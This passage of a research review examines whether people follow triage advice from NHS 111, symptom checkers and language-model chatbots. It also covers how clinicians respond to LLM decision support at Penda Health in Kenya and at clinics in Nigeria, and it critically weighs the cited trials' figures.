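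The two English figures for following emergency advice, 42% in London and 69% in Yorkshire, come from the same service over roughly the same years. The gap probably has more to do with how visits were counted than with differences between the patients. In London, the emergency department had to be the next service the caller used, so the 22% of callers who went first to an out-of-hours GP, an urgent care centre or something similar did not count. In Yorkshire, any emergency visit within two days counted. It is hard to interpret how often patients followed advice without knowing which rule the researchers used.

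In both English studies, only about 70% of ambulance calls led to the expected record, even though an ambulance seems to leave the caller less to decide. Paramedics sometimes treat people at home, and the ambulance service may decide after the call that a slower response is enough. So some callers in the other 30% did what the call handler asked.

### How many of these callers changed their plans

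The Australian nurses usually recorded what callers had intended to do before they rang, so researchers can estimate how many people went to hospital without having planned to. The English records don't allow this estimate.

In 1,638 calls, nurses advised going to an emergency department immediately, and the patient went in 1,124 of them. The caller had already intended to go or to ring for an ambulance in 519 of the 1,638 calls, and the nurse did not record the caller's intention in another 96. Even if all 615 of those patients went, 509 others (31% of the 1,638) went after the caller had mentioned a different plan or no plan.

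This is some of the best evidence that remote advice can get people to hospital, but it does not prove that the advice was why they went. Some of the patients would have got worse and gone anyway. Nurses also could not always ask at the start of the call what callers planned to do, so some callers may have described a plan that the conversation had already changed.

Callers' existing plans still mattered a great deal. Those who had meant to seek emergency care had 2.6 times the odds of going compared with those who had meant to look after themselves. This was true both when the nurse advised emergency care and when the nurse recommended self-care or another non-urgent option.

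A study from Bradford comes closer to showing what happens without advice. In *Emergency department attendance by callers to NHS111 who end the call*, Pilbery, Lewis and Simpson (2026) compared 168,609 callers who got through to NHS 111 with 19,056 who hung up before anyone assessed them. Within 72 hours, 21% of those who got through had been to an emergency department, against 7.2% of those who hung up. Those who went after hanging up took a median of nine hours to get there, compared with seven for those who had got through.

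The two groups almost certainly differed, so this result does not show that NHS 111 triples emergency visits. People are more likely to hang up if the problem is minor or has started to improve, and some may have used the NHS 111 website instead. Pilbery and colleagues adjusted for age, sex, ethnicity, deprivation and time of day, but they had no measure of how ill the callers were, and they rightly present the result as an association.

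### People who went to hospital against the advice

In Yorkshire, 10.5% of callers whom NHS 111 had advised to look after themselves or seek primary care went to an emergency department within 48 hours, making 289,748 visits in four years. Hospitals admitted 36.7% of these callers, compared with 15.8% of those who went to an emergency department because NHS 111 had told them to.

| Advice | Went to an emergency department | Of those, admitted | Of those, not urgent |
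| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Self-care or primary care | 10.5% | 36.7% | 11.7% |
| Emergency department | 68.6% | 15.8% | 16.5% |
| Ambulance | 69.7% | 50.9% | 5.2% |

Some of these patients had not really rejected the advice. GPs must have sent some of them on to hospital, but Lewis and colleagues had no GP records. Call handlers may have told others to go to hospital if they got worse. In the self-care group, 18.2% went to an emergency department, compared with 8.5% of callers advised to seek primary care. Half of those who went from the self-care group arrived within about an hour. That group also includes people who abandoned the call before getting any recommendation, which probably helps explain both the higher rate and the quick arrivals.

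Admission also does not prove that the advice was wrong. Hospitals admit older people more readily, and a patient can become seriously ill several hours after a handler dealt with the call correctly. The 106,207 people admitted were only 3.8% of everyone who received this kind of advice.

Still, many of them clearly needed a hospital, and at least some got there because they did not follow the advice they were given. The low admission rate among people who followed emergency advice suggests that NHS 111 also sent many people to hospital who could have gone elsewhere, so some of the 31% who stayed away may have been right too. A tool that persuaded everyone to follow its advice would stop people from ignoring bad advice as well as good, so whether it improved their health would depend on how often the advice was right.

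Records can also mislead researchers who use them to judge the advice itself. Sexton, Grimley and colleagues (2025), in *Safety and accuracy of digitally supported primary and secondary urgent care*, studied 98,946 NHS 111 calls in which a call handler and then a clinician assessed the patient. Of the patients whom clinicians thought needed care within two hours, 46.0% went to an emergency department within the next day, compared with 20.8% of those whom call handlers thought needed care that soon.

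Sexton and colleagues conclude that clinicians are more accurate. But patients heard from the clinician last, and may have gone to hospital because the clinician told them to. This would make the clinician's assessment look correct even if the patient had not needed to go. Admission is a better test because a hospital doctor has to agree to it, and clinicians also did better on that measure, with 18.0% against 9.2%. So clinicians probably were more accurate, but it is hard to say by how much.

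### No comparable study of a language model

Searches of PubMed and preprints found no study that uses health records to follow people after a language model alone advised them where to seek care. The closest studies each lack an essential part of this design.

Google tested *SymptomAI*, a set of conversational agents built on its Gemini model, with 13,917 users of the Fitbit app between June 2025 and April 2026. Two weeks after the conversation, the researchers asked participants to report any diagnosis they had received from a health professional, and 1,228 reported one at some point in the study. The researchers could use these reports to check the model's suggested diagnoses, but not to count how many people saw a doctor, since some who did will have left without a diagnosis or ignored the survey. They had more than 500,000 days of data from participants' wearable devices but did not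 link the conversations to records of care.

The field experiment in a Chinese hospital used data on real visits, but its patients had booked a doctor's appointment before they consulted the chatbot.

*Demographics, Clinical Content, Use Patterns, and Care-Seeking Intent* (Marecka, Nowicka and colleagues, 2026) analysed 116,890 sessions on a public symptom-checking website. Visitors chose between an ordinary questionnaire and a conversation with a language model. The model handled only the conversation, and the same medical software determined the recommended level of care in both versions. All the authors worked for the company that makes the software.

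At the end, the website asked people what they intended to do. After advice to go to an emergency department, 23.7% of those who used the conversation intended to go, compared with 10.5% of those who used the questionnaire. After self-care advice, the figures were 85.4% and 61.9%. A conversation may be more persuasive than a questionnaire. But people chose which version to use, and 31% of conversation users answered the question, compared with 6% of questionnaire users, so the conversation group may have contained more people inclined to take the tool seriously.

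Even the higher figure for emergency advice is far below the 42% to 69% of callers who went to an emergency department after telephone advice. This gap doesn't show that people are less likely to follow advice from a chatbot than from a telephone line, because Marecka and colleagues measured intentions, and in ESSENCE more people went to an emergency department than had planned to.

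## Why people act on advice or set it aside

Many callers whom telephone services sent to an emergency department do not seem to have gone. This is worrying because many of them may have ignored good advice. The best-known experiment on whether people can recognise bad advice when they read it suggests that they are not very good at it.

### Whether people can tell good advice from bad

In *People over trust AI-generated medical responses*, Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024) collected 150 questions that doctors had answered on HealthTap, an online medical service, and had GPT-3 answer them too. Four physicians rated whether each AI answer was accurate, choosing "yes", "maybe" or "no". Their combined ratings put 56% of the answers in the high-accuracy group and 44% in the low-accuracy one.

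In the main experiment, 96 members of the public each read ten questions and one answer to each question. The answers came at random from 30 by doctors, 30 accurate ones by the AI and 30 less accurate ones by the AI. Readers weren't told who had written them. They imagined being the patient and rated each answer, mostly on a scale from 1 to 5.

| Readers' judgement | Doctors' answers | Accurate AI answers | Less accurate AI answers |
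| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The answer is valid | 81% | 95% | 87% |
| Trustworthiness | 3.85 | 4.26 | 4.06 |
| Willingness to follow the advice | 3.68 | 4.00 | 3.85 |
| Inclination to seek medical attention afterwards | 3.42 | 3.56 | 3.66 |

The differences in the last two rows could be due to chance. Readers were therefore about as willing to act on the less accurate AI answers as on the accurate ones. In a separate experiment, 98 other people guessed whether a doctor or an AI had written each answer. They were right about half the time, and were about as confident when they were wrong as when they were right. The journal *NEJM AI* published the research in 2025 as *People Overtrust AI-Generated Medical Advice despite Low Accuracy*.

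That title slightly overstates the evidence. The low-accuracy group could include answers that most of the physicians had marked "maybe", so some may have been incomplete rather than wrong. Readers also rated the accurate answers slightly higher for validity, trust and willingness to follow the advice. They may have had some ability to tell the two groups apart, but the experiment, with 96 people, was too small to confirm it. The doctors' answers were also easy to outperform, because many were hurried notes that readers found harder to understand than the AI's answers.

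Still, any ability to tell good advice from bad was weak, so more persuasive replies would probably lead people to follow more of both. Suppose a chatbot advises 100 people, correctly in 80 cases, and three quarters of them follow the advice whatever its quality. Sixty people act on good advice and 15 on bad. If the company makes the replies more persuasive, so that 90% of people follow them, 12 more people act on good advice they would have wrongly doubted, but three more act on bad advice that their doubt would have protected them from.

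Real patients can feel their symptoms, which these readers could not. Someone whose pain is getting worse has a reason to reject reassuring advice, however well written it is. This may be why some of the Yorkshire callers rightly went to an emergency department against NHS 111's advice.

A reviewer of the ChatGPT Health test suggested that its authors cite Shekar's finding, and Ramaswamy and colleagues used it to argue that people will act on the tool's recommendations even in an emergency. The experiment is weak support for that. Its readers were not ill, and the questions covered matters such as how to tape an athlete's fingers as well as symptoms. (Physicians can also struggle to judge a model's advice: in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), a supporting citation made them more likely to accept correct answers and less likely to resist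 wrong ones.)

### The AI label

Shekar's main experiment hid the source of the advice, but people who open a chatbot know that they are using an AI. *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice* (Reis, Reis and Kunde, 2024) tested whether this knowledge matters. The researchers wrote four exchanges between a patient and an online adviser, about giving up smoking, colonoscopy, agoraphobia and acid reflux, and all participants read the same text. Some believed that a doctor had written the advice, some that an AI had, and some that an AI had written it and a doctor had revised it.

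In the first study, with 1,050 people, participants rated the advice as less reliable and less empathetic if they believed an AI was involved. The second study found the same among 1,230 people representative of the UK population. Participants in that study were also less willing to follow advice labeled as involving AI, even when the label said a doctor supervised it.

The effect was fairly small. A randomly chosen person from the doctor group would be more willing to follow the advice than a randomly chosen person from an AI group about 59% of the time, compared with 50% if the label made no difference. Shekar and colleagues also tested labels on 100 people and found little effect apart from some differences in trust. But with only about 33 people per label, they could easily have missed an effect of this size.

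People seem to be wary partly of the AI label itself, whatever the AI is used for. *Public Perception of Physicians Who Use Artificial Intelligence* describes an experiment in which 1,276 adults rated a fictional doctor. They were less willing to book an appointment if they read that the doctor used AI, even if only for administrative work, which has little to do with the quality of medical advice.

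The label experiments measure how much less people trust an AI than a doctor, and people can trust an AI less and still trust it a good deal. These findings therefore don't necessarily conflict with the UK trial, in which about three quarters of people said they had followed GPT-4o's advice. Landrum, Verma and Kehrberg (2026), in *Trusting Generative AI for Health Advice*, asked 1,502 American adults whether a fictional patient should take some advice, on a scale from 1 (definitely no) to 4 (definitely yes). The average was 3.36 when the advice supposedly came from a human nurse, 3.22 for ChatGPT, and 3.20 for an "AI nurse" trained on medical data. People clearly preferred the human, but on average they also favoured taking the AI's advice.

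People at home rarely choose between a doctor's advice and a chatbot's at the same moment. Late at night, the alternative to a chatbot may be a search engine or nothing. *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (2026) draws on research that distinguishes trust in a system from reliance on it. Reliance also depends on how confident people are in their own judgement and on what else they could use. In the second study by Reis and colleagues, participants could save a link to the service that had supposedly given the advice. About as many saved it when they thought the adviser was an AI (18.5%) as when they thought it was a doctor (19.3%), although they trusted the AI less.

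People who strongly distrust AI are unlikely to open a chatbot, so surveys of users mostly leave them out. Once someone is using an automated tool, reminding them that it is automated may have little effect on whether they follow its advice. In Kopka and colleagues' trial of a mock symptom checker, 76.4% of participants followed the advice when the page had an AI icon, 77.5% when it had a company logo, and 79.4% when it had a picture of a doctor. These differences could all be due to chance.

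Reis and colleagues suggest that people may distrust AI because they think it ignores what is particular to them. If so, people should be more likely to follow a chatbot's advice when it visibly uses their personal information. But in the UK trial, personalisation raised the share of people who reported following the advice by only about four percentage points.

The AI label may even be an advantage with some people. Landrum and colleagues found that people who were more sceptical of medicine rated the AI nurse as more competent, but the relationship was weak, and they found no such pattern for ChatGPT.

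### Existing plans and certainty

People usually have some idea of how serious a problem is before they ask about it. Psychologists use a measure called the weight of advice to describe how far a piece of advice moves them from that first idea. It is the change in the person's estimate divided by the distance between the first estimate and the advice:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate)

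A value of 0 means that the person did not move, and a value of 1 means that they adopted the advice completely.

Gomez, Yin and colleagues (2024), in *How large language model-powered conversational agents influence decision making*, applied this measure to triage. Participants rated the urgency of a case on a slider from 0 to 100, divided into self-care (0 to 25), non-urgent care (25 to 50), urgent care (50 to 75) and emergency (75 to 100). The model recommended one of these levels, and the researchers used the midpoint of its range as the value of the advice.

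The weight of advice measures how much advice influences people, which is different from whether they follow it. Suppose someone first rates a friend's stomach ache at 20, which is self-care. The model recommends urgent care, which counts as 62.5, and the person moves the slider to 46. That is 26 of a possible 42.5 points, so the weight of advice is 0.61. The advice influenced them considerably, but they did not follow it, because 46 is still in the range for non-urgent care. Someone who started at 60 and stayed there would have a weight of 0, even though their choice agrees with the model's.

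The researchers recruited 49 participants for the experiment through university channels and Reddit. Each participant judged five cases about the relatives or children of friends, discussed each case with GPT-4, and then judged it again. The researchers instructed GPT-4 to be analytical and explain its reasoning with 21 participants, and to be warm and empathetic with the other 28.

The average weight of advice was 0.62 with the analytical version and 0.63 with the empathetic one, so the chatbot's manner made no visible difference. But this was a weak test of manner, because participants did not rate the empathetic version as clearly warmer, even though the two versions got very different scores from a program that measures empathy in text.

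People's confidence in their first answer mattered more. For each extra point of confidence on a five-point scale, they gave the advice 0.18 less weight. On that trend, the least confident people would move all the way to the model's advice and the most confident about a third of the way. But individuals varied widely in how much weight they gave the advice, and confidence and the chatbot's manner together explained only about 6% of that variation.

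The averages probably overstate the model's influence somewhat. Gomez and colleagues ignored the direction of each change, so a person who moved away from the advice also got a positive score. The ratio also becomes very large when the first estimate is close to the advice, and the team removed 19 of the 245 judgements as outliers.

Participants chose the right level of care in 35% of cases before the conversation with the chatbot and 47% after it. Their confidence also rose, although they were still wrong more often than right. No group reconsidered the cases without the chatbot, so some of the improvement may have come from thinking about the cases a second time.

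Kopka and colleagues found the same pattern in their much larger trial. The odds that a participant would switch to the mock app's advice fell by about 30% for every ten extra points of certainty on a 100-point scale. Sticking with one's own judgment can be sensible, because a confident person may have information that the tool lacks. But the team's earlier research found that laypeople make most of their errors about urgency when they feel certain, partly because they feel certain most of the time. Many of the people who are wrong about urgency are therefore among the least likely to be swayed by advice.

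A chatbot's reply can also make it easy for people to keep to an existing plan. Hua and colleagues examined a reply to a dizzy user that contained home remedies, conditions for calling an ambulance, and questions. Someone who received it could stay at home or go to hospital, whichever they already wanted to do, and truthfully say that they had followed the chatbot's advice.

### Cost, time and embarrassment

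A person can accept advice and still be unable to act on it. Language models usually advise people to see a professional. In *Disclaimers and Referral Patterns for Medical Advice Across Urgency Levels*, Reis, Agha-Mir-Salim and colleagues gave four models 227 real questions that patients had sent to online doctors. Two raters judged about a third of the questions to be of low urgency, meaning that online advice was enough to begin with. Yet 97% of the 908 replies advised consulting a professional, at least if the symptoms continued or got worse.

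The same researchers cite a survey in which people without regular access to primary care were especially likely to ask chatbots about their health. Many people who get advice from chatbots may therefore have no regular doctor to call. Some American users in the Gallup survey had turned to AI because they could not pay for a visit, so they may be unable to follow advice to see a doctor.

Time and distance can have the same effect. A chatbot may tell someone on a Friday evening to see a doctor within two days when their practice is closed until Monday. They have to choose between going to an emergency department, which is more care than the chatbot recommended, and waiting longer than it recommended. People who would lose a day's pay or have to travel for hours to see a doctor face a similar choice.

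In *More than Decision Support*, Cao, Ji and colleagues (2026) followed 25 patients in China who used chatbots during an illness. For four weeks the patients kept a diary of what they asked, what their doctors said and how they felt about both, and the researchers then interviewed them. China has few family doctors to guide patients, so people usually go straight to a hospital, where they compete for appointments and wait a long time for a consultation that may last only a few minutes. Fourteen of the 25 asked a chatbot which hospital or department to choose.

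One woman's diary shows how a person's response to the same kind of advice can change within days. When she had an inflamed ear, two chatbots told her it could be serious and needed examining, and she decided at once to go to hospital. A week later she complained that the chatbot kept telling her to see a doctor when she wanted to know how to care for herself at home. She saw clinicians 13 times in the four weeks, more than anyone else in the study, so by then another visit may have seemed a poor use of her time.

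Embarrassment is another obstacle, and a chatbot can help with it. A young woman with a gynaecological problem feared that doctors would assume she had behaved recklessly. She wrote that she felt encouraged after talking to Doubao, a Chinese chatbot, and went for a check-up. A patient with a knee problem said that she could ask the chatbot anything without worrying that it would dismiss her question, whereas some doctors were impatient. A chatbot's recommendation to see a doctor might also reassure people who are afraid of wasting the doctor's time, though the patients whom Cao and colleagues quote do not mention that fear.

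The diaries don't show how common any of these reasons are, because Cao and colleagues did not count how often cost, distance, opening hours or work kept someone from seeking care. All 25 patients expected several visits when they signed up, but three of them, including one with chest pain, saw no clinician during the study, and Cao and colleagues do not explain why. Most participants were young women with degrees who were used to AI. The researchers paid $1.50 for each day's entry about a consultation and nothing for days without one, which gave people a reason to keep asking the chatbot.

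If obstacles matter this much, removing one could change behaviour more than better advice would. The booking links in the Portuguese ESSENCE study may have worked this way.

### Advice to go and advice to stay

The evidence conflicts on whether people are more reluctant to follow advice to go to hospital or advice to stay at home. Users of older symptom checkers often resisted advice to seek emergency care, including nearly half of those who received it from Isabel.

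Landrum and colleagues found the opposite in a scenario about chest discomfort. Some participants read advice to seek emergency care immediately. Others read that a heart attack was unlikely and that the patient should treat acid reflux, which was accurate given the details. On a four-point scale, agreement that the patient should take the advice was 0.41 points lower for the reflux advice, more than twice the difference between the human nurse and either AI.

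In the mock symptom checker trial, people were about as ready to switch in either direction.

Part of the explanation may be that Landrum's participants were judging advice to somebody else. They could say that a fictional patient should go to hospital without having to do anything themselves, whereas the Isabel users would have had to travel, wait and perhaps pay. People may therefore agree with advice to seek emergency care and still not go.

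The reflux advice was both surprising and less urgent, and the experiment can't separate the effects of the two. In another scenario, about diet and cholesterol, nobody had to decide where to seek care. People were still less willing to accept the surprising advice, though the difference was only 0.16 points. So people probably resisted the advice to stay at home with reflux partly because it was unexpected.

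Kopka and colleagues suggest that how people respond to advice depends on the decision they face. People may accept a tool's advice on whether they need a professional at all, but rely on it less when choosing between an emergency department and an ordinary doctor. Kopka's trial tested only the first decision, with a skin complaint that was harmless either way, whereas the Isabel users faced the second.

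The survey of the Dutch triage app had a similar result. People were most willing to follow advice to see their own GP, and less willing to use an out-of-hours service or to wait and see. They may be most comfortable with the middle option. If so, they are unlikely to reject a language model's advice to see a doctor about a minor complaint, which is one of the most common errors these models make.

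## When a clinician receives the model's advice

People who consult a chatbot at home have to judge its advice without medical training and then act on it themselves. A clinician who receives the advice is trained to judge it and can often act on it immediately. Researchers have tested this arrangement with thousands of real patients and followed up many of them to see whether they got better.

Michigan Public (2026) describes a case from Penda Health, a chain of clinics in Nairobi where an AI tool checks clinicians' notes during the visit. The tool prompted a clinician named Njeri to refer an infant to a specialist, who confirmed the diagnosis and started treatment. Njeri says that without the tool, "that child would have just gone home". If the parents had used a chatbot instead, they would have had to notice the problem, describe it, believe the reply and find a specialist.

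### What a clinician adds

A patient at home can report feeling breathless, but a clinician can also listen to their chest and measure their blood oxygen. This information makes a large difference to a model's advice. In the Mount Sinai test, ChatGPT Health over-triaged far fewer home-care cases when it had measurements and test results.

The clinician also chooses what information to give the model, and knows that a headache's sudden onset matters more than the film the patient was watching. But the model then depends on the clinician's notes, so if the clinician never asks about the onset, the model lacks that detail just as it would if the patient had left it out.

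A clinician who reads the advice can order a test, prescribe a drug, refer the patient or admit them to hospital. This removes some of the obstacles that stop people at home from acting on advice, such as not having a doctor to call, but the patient still has to take the drug or go to the referral appointment.

Finally, the clinician is responsible for the decision. At Penda, any staff member can report a possible harm, and a quality team reviews the case. When someone stays at home on a chatbot's advice and gets worse, usually no one reviews what happened.

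### Ignoring good advice and accepting bad advice

A clinician can also make the outcome worse by ignoring correct advice or accepting wrong advice. A clinician who rejects half of all recommendations, good and bad alike, halves both the harm and the benefit the model can bring.

*Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* summarises a 2024 trial by Goh and colleagues, the best-known early evidence that doctors might fail to use good advice. Fifty physicians had an hour to work through up to six written cases, and the researchers scored their diagnostic reasoning. The median score was 76% for physicians who could use an LLM and 74% for those with only conventional resources, a difference that could be due to chance. The LLM alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the physicians without it.

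Physicians therefore gained little from a tool that did much better than they did, which shows that giving doctors a good model may not be enough to improve their reasoning. But the cases were already written up, so the physicians could not use their skill at questioning and examining patients. The result therefore does not show that patients would be better off with the model alone.

Later results are mixed. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* cites a subsequent trial that found a modest improvement when physicians used GPT-4 for patient care tasks and received the information in stages. *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases* reports that LLM suggestions helped less experienced physicians diagnose rare blood diseases but did not help specialists. The medical students in the rheumatology trial,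 who had even less experience, more than doubled their share of correct diagnoses. People with less experience seem to gain more, which is encouraging for clinics with few doctors.

People who know less may also find it harder to reject bad advice. The blood disease researchers found that biased output from the model greatly reduced the benefit. *Augmentation or erosion* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct, but only 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%.

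The suggestions were about images and did not come from a language model, and users would probably stop trusting a real product that was wrong in 12 of 40 cases. Still, the experiment is a reason not to assume that an expert will catch a machine's mistakes.

### The first study at Penda Health

*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) tested AI Consult, the tool that Njeri used. Penda's patients mostly see clinical officers, who have three years of academic training and a one-year internship. As a clinical officer fills in the electronic record, GPT-4o checks each part in the background. A green tick means it found no problem, and a yellow bell means there is optional advice. A red alert opens a window that the clinician must acknowledge before going on, but the clinician makes the final decision.

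From the end of January to mid-April 2025, Penda gave the tool to a randomly chosen half of the clinicians in each of 15 clinics. The total in the paper's abstract is 39,849 visits, but the two groups add up to 39,579 (20,589 with the tool and 18,990 without). The smaller number is probably right, because it matches the paper's count of eligible visits after exclusions.

A panel of 108 physicians rated the notes from a random sample of 5,666 visits, without knowing which clinicians had the tool. The main results cover March and April, after clinicians had a month to get used to the tool.

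| Type of error | Relative reduction with the tool | Visits needed to prevent one error |
| --- | --- | --- |
| History-taking | 32% | 11 |
| Choice of tests | 10% | 28 |
| Diagnosis | 16% | 18 |
| Treatment | 13% | 14 |

In absolute terms, the tool prevented a diagnostic error in about 5 or 6 of every 100 visits and a treatment error in about 7. These are large effects for a cheap tool. The figures also imply that the panel found a treatment error in more than half of visits without the tool, so most errors remained even with it.

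The panel saw only the notes, and the tool changed how clinicians wrote them. By the end of the study, the typical note was about 600 characters long with the tool and 490 without it. A clinician who asks about allergies but doesn't record the answer looks careless to a reader, and the tool reminds clinicians to record such things. Some of the errors it prevented may therefore have been gaps in the notes rather than in the care. The panel members also agreed only modestly about which visits contained errors. When GPT-4.1 rated the notes instead, the reduction in treatment errors rose to 21.5%. Korom and colleagues suggest this may be because a language model had already shaped the notes to suit a language model's standards.

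Eight days after the visit, Penda phoned patients to ask how they were, and about 61% did not answer. Among those who did, 3.8% of patients whose clinicians had the tool were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% of patients whose clinicians did not. The difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.234).

Patients' behaviour after the visit may also be a poor guide to the quality of their care. Patients given an inappropriate drug were less likely to seek care elsewhere (7.9%) than those given only appropriate drugs (12.3%). They may have been satisfied because they left with the medicine they wanted.

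OpenAI funded the study and helped to analyse it, and several of the authors worked for OpenAI or Penda.

### Getting clinicians to respond to alerts

An earlier version of AI Consult gave advice only when the clinician clicked a button, and clinicians used it in about 60% of visits. The new version ran automatically, but clinicians did not necessarily act on its advice.

Penda tracked the share of visits that ended with a red alert unresolved. It could do this for both groups because the tool also ran invisibly for clinicians who did not have access to it. At the start, the share was 35% to 40% in both groups, so seeing the alerts made almost no difference. Penda's staff reviewed the alerts and considered most of them good.

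Some of the reasons were practical. The tool was slow when many clinicians used it at once. Some clinicians wrote their notes after sending the patient to the pharmacy, so the advice came too late. Even a short delay could matter, because clinicians found it awkward to take back a plan they had just explained to a patient.

Penda made the tool faster and coached clinicians to write their notes during the visit. Respected colleagues explained how they used it, and managers showed each clinician how their rate of unresolved alerts compared with everyone else's. The rate of unresolved alerts then fell to about 20% in the group with the tool and stayed at 40% in the group without it. The reduction in treatment errors was 4.3% in the first month, which could be due to chance, and 12.7% afterwards.

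Clinicians also seemed to learn from the alerts. The share of visits in which the tool's first response was red fell from 45% to 35% among clinicians who could see the responses, and barely changed among those who could not. However, the extra attention made visits longer, typically 16.4 minutes with the tool and 13.0 without.

Two patients whose cases staff reported for a safety review had died. One was a young adult with chest pain. The tool had produced several red alerts, but the clinician did not have access to it and nobody could see them. The other was an infant with fever, vomiting and low oxygen, whose clinician did have access. The tool had recommended giving oxygen and reassessing the child's breathing, but this was early in the study, when alerts did not always appear, and nobody knows whether the clinician saw them. The reviewers found no case in which the tool's advice had caused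 harm.

### The randomised trial that followed

*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* reports a trial that ran in 16 Penda clinics between April and July 2025 and was designed mainly to test patient outcomes. Three authors, all from Penda, also worked on the first study, but OpenAI had no part in the design or analysis. The researchers randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without AI Consult and phoned their patients 3 and 14 days after the visit. They lost touch with only about 1% of patients, so the results are much more reliable than those from Penda's earlier calls.

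The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included returning with unresolved symptoms, unexpectedly needing emergency or higher-level care, and harm such as a missed diagnosis or death. Physicians who did not know which group a patient was in decided which events counted as failures.

Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) in the group with the tool and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) in the group without it. After adjustment for the clinic and the clinical officer, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, but the plausible range was from 45% lower to 8% higher.

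Results were slightly better in the group without the tool before adjustment, but better in the group with it afterwards. The direction presumably changed because some clinics contributed many more patients to one group than to the other. One clinic had 329 patients in the group with the tool and 24 in the group without it. The adjustment was appropriate, but a result that changes direction after adjustment is weak evidence of a benefit.

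The researchers estimate that the tool's effect was between 13 fewer failures and 1 more per 1,000 patients. They had designed the trial to detect a large effect, a fall from 2% to 1%. They calculate that detecting a modest effect on rare events such as hospital admission and death would take more than 100,000 patients. The trial was also too small to rule out rare harms, although the reviewers attributed none of the 33 serious events to the tool.

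In a review of 2,000 visits, physicians again preferred the notes of clinicians who had the tool. The odds of a better rating were about 70% higher for both the diagnosis and the treatment plan. The University of Birmingham, which helped run the trial, emphasised this result in the title of its announcement, *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial*.

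But the tool made little difference to how clinicians handled the particular problems the researchers checked. Clinicians with the tool were no more likely to use antibiotics correctly for fever, to diagnose high blood pressure or to refer malnourished children to a nutritionist. Some of these patient groups were small, so the trial could have missed an improvement. Spending on antibiotics did fall by about 15 US cents per patient, more than the 4 cents per patient it cost to run the model.

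One likely reason for the small effect is that clinicians often did not follow the tool's advice. An expert panel reviewed 1,000 red alerts and judged 92% of them definitely or mostly safe and appropriate, and 4% at least somewhat unsafe or inappropriate. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 19.5% of cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%. The panel thought the clinicians' decision about whether to follow it was justified in only 28.4% of cases. Unlike in the first study, the researchers added no incentives to use the tool.

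The panel may have judged the clinicians too harshly, since it could not see everything they saw. In the first study, one clinician complained of red alerts for prescribing injections even when the notes recorded that the patient was vomiting everything. Still, bad advice was rare in this trial, so rejecting alerts could prevent little harm and might have lost patients a good deal of benefit.

Penda may also have been a difficult place to show an improvement. It already audited its clinicians' work regularly, and 98% of patients in the group without the tool had no treatment failure. A clinic with weaker supervision might gain more from the tool. Two weeks is too short to see the benefits of treating a condition like high blood pressure.

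### Two verdicts on the same care plans in Nigeria

In *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery*, Abaluck, Pless and colleagues (2026) studied 660 visits to two private clinics in Kano, Nigeria, in the first half of 2025. They asked both physicians who had met the patients and physicians who had only read about them to judge a model's effect.

Each patient first saw a community health worker with a three-year diploma, who wrote a care plan. The health worker then received feedback on the plan from an LLM and revised it. A physician at the clinic then examined the same patient from scratch and treated them. The physician later rated both plans without being told which was which. Neither plan affected the patient's care, so the study could compare the plans safely but could not measure their effect on health.

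In response to the model's feedback, the health workers changed prescriptions in 54% of cases, diagnoses in 41% and tests in 33%. In 95% of cases, they said the model had helped them provide better care.

The physicians who had examined the patients saw little improvement. They found something wrong with 64% of the original plans and almost as many of the revised ones. Missing medicines became slightly less common, falling from about 38% of plans to 36%, and so did missing care instructions. The diagnoses did not improve, and tests unlikely to be useful rose from 8 to about 10 per 100 patients.

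Three academic physicians also reviewed the plans of 59 patients from the written records, with two physicians reviewing each patient's plans. They found errors in 63% of the original plans, and the share was 16 percentage points lower for the revised plans. The physicians who had treated these patients rated the same plans and found a drop of only 4 points, which could be due to chance.

The evidence for this contrast is limited. With so few patients, the treating physicians' ratings are consistent with anything from a fall of about 13 points to a rise of about 6. Abaluck and colleagues chose the 59 patients because the original plan had seemed especially harmful or the two plans' ratings differed a lot, so the academic reviewers might have seen a smaller improvement across all the patients.

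For a check that did not depend on anyone's opinion, the researchers offered patients with relevant symptoms laboratory tests for malaria, urinary tract infection and anaemia. After the model's feedback, health workers dropped 30 malaria tests that would have been negative. They also added 27 tests for anaemia and 15 for urinary infection, but only one anaemia test and one urinary test were positive. Overall, patients' plans were no more likely to include the right treatment for these conditions.

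In one case, a health worker turned good advice into a bad plan. The model had suggested starting treatment only if a malaria test was positive. The health worker instead removed the test from the plan and kept the malaria drug. The patient did have malaria, so the drug was right, but the health worker would have given it without confirming the diagnosis.

### Why the reviewers and the treating physicians disagreed

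Someone reading a medical record can tell whether a plan is complete and fits the rest of the record, but can't notice a symptom that nobody wrote down or tell that a patient is much sicker than the notes suggest. Language models are good at making text complete and consistent, so people who judge only the text may overestimate how much the care has improved. The Nigerian reviewers also had the treating physician's notes and the test results, which should have reduced this problem, but they had never met the patients.

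Missing information was only part of the reason the academic reviewers and treating physicians disagreed. When Abaluck and colleagues looked at individual cases, they found that the two groups disagreed mainly about patients with uncontrolled high blood pressure. The model often led health workers to do more about the condition, and the academic reviewers thought this would prevent a good deal of harm, more than the treating physicians expected.

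Suppose a patient with high blood pressure comes in about a cough. An academic physician may think of the stroke the patient could have in ten years, and may understand that risk better than the treating physician does. But the treating physician may know that the patient does not want another daily medicine and probably won't keep taking it. Researchers would have to follow such patients for years to find out which physician is right.

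Abaluck and colleagues also examined how well health workers chose among the model's suggestions. They used GPT-5 to sort the suggestions by whether each would bring the worker's plan closer to the treating physician's.

| Effect of following the suggestion | Suggestions per 100 patients | Followed | Share followed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Closer to the physician's plan | 198 | 74 | 37% |
| Further from the physician's plan | 132 | 44 | 34% |
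| Unclear | 45 | 9 | 19% |

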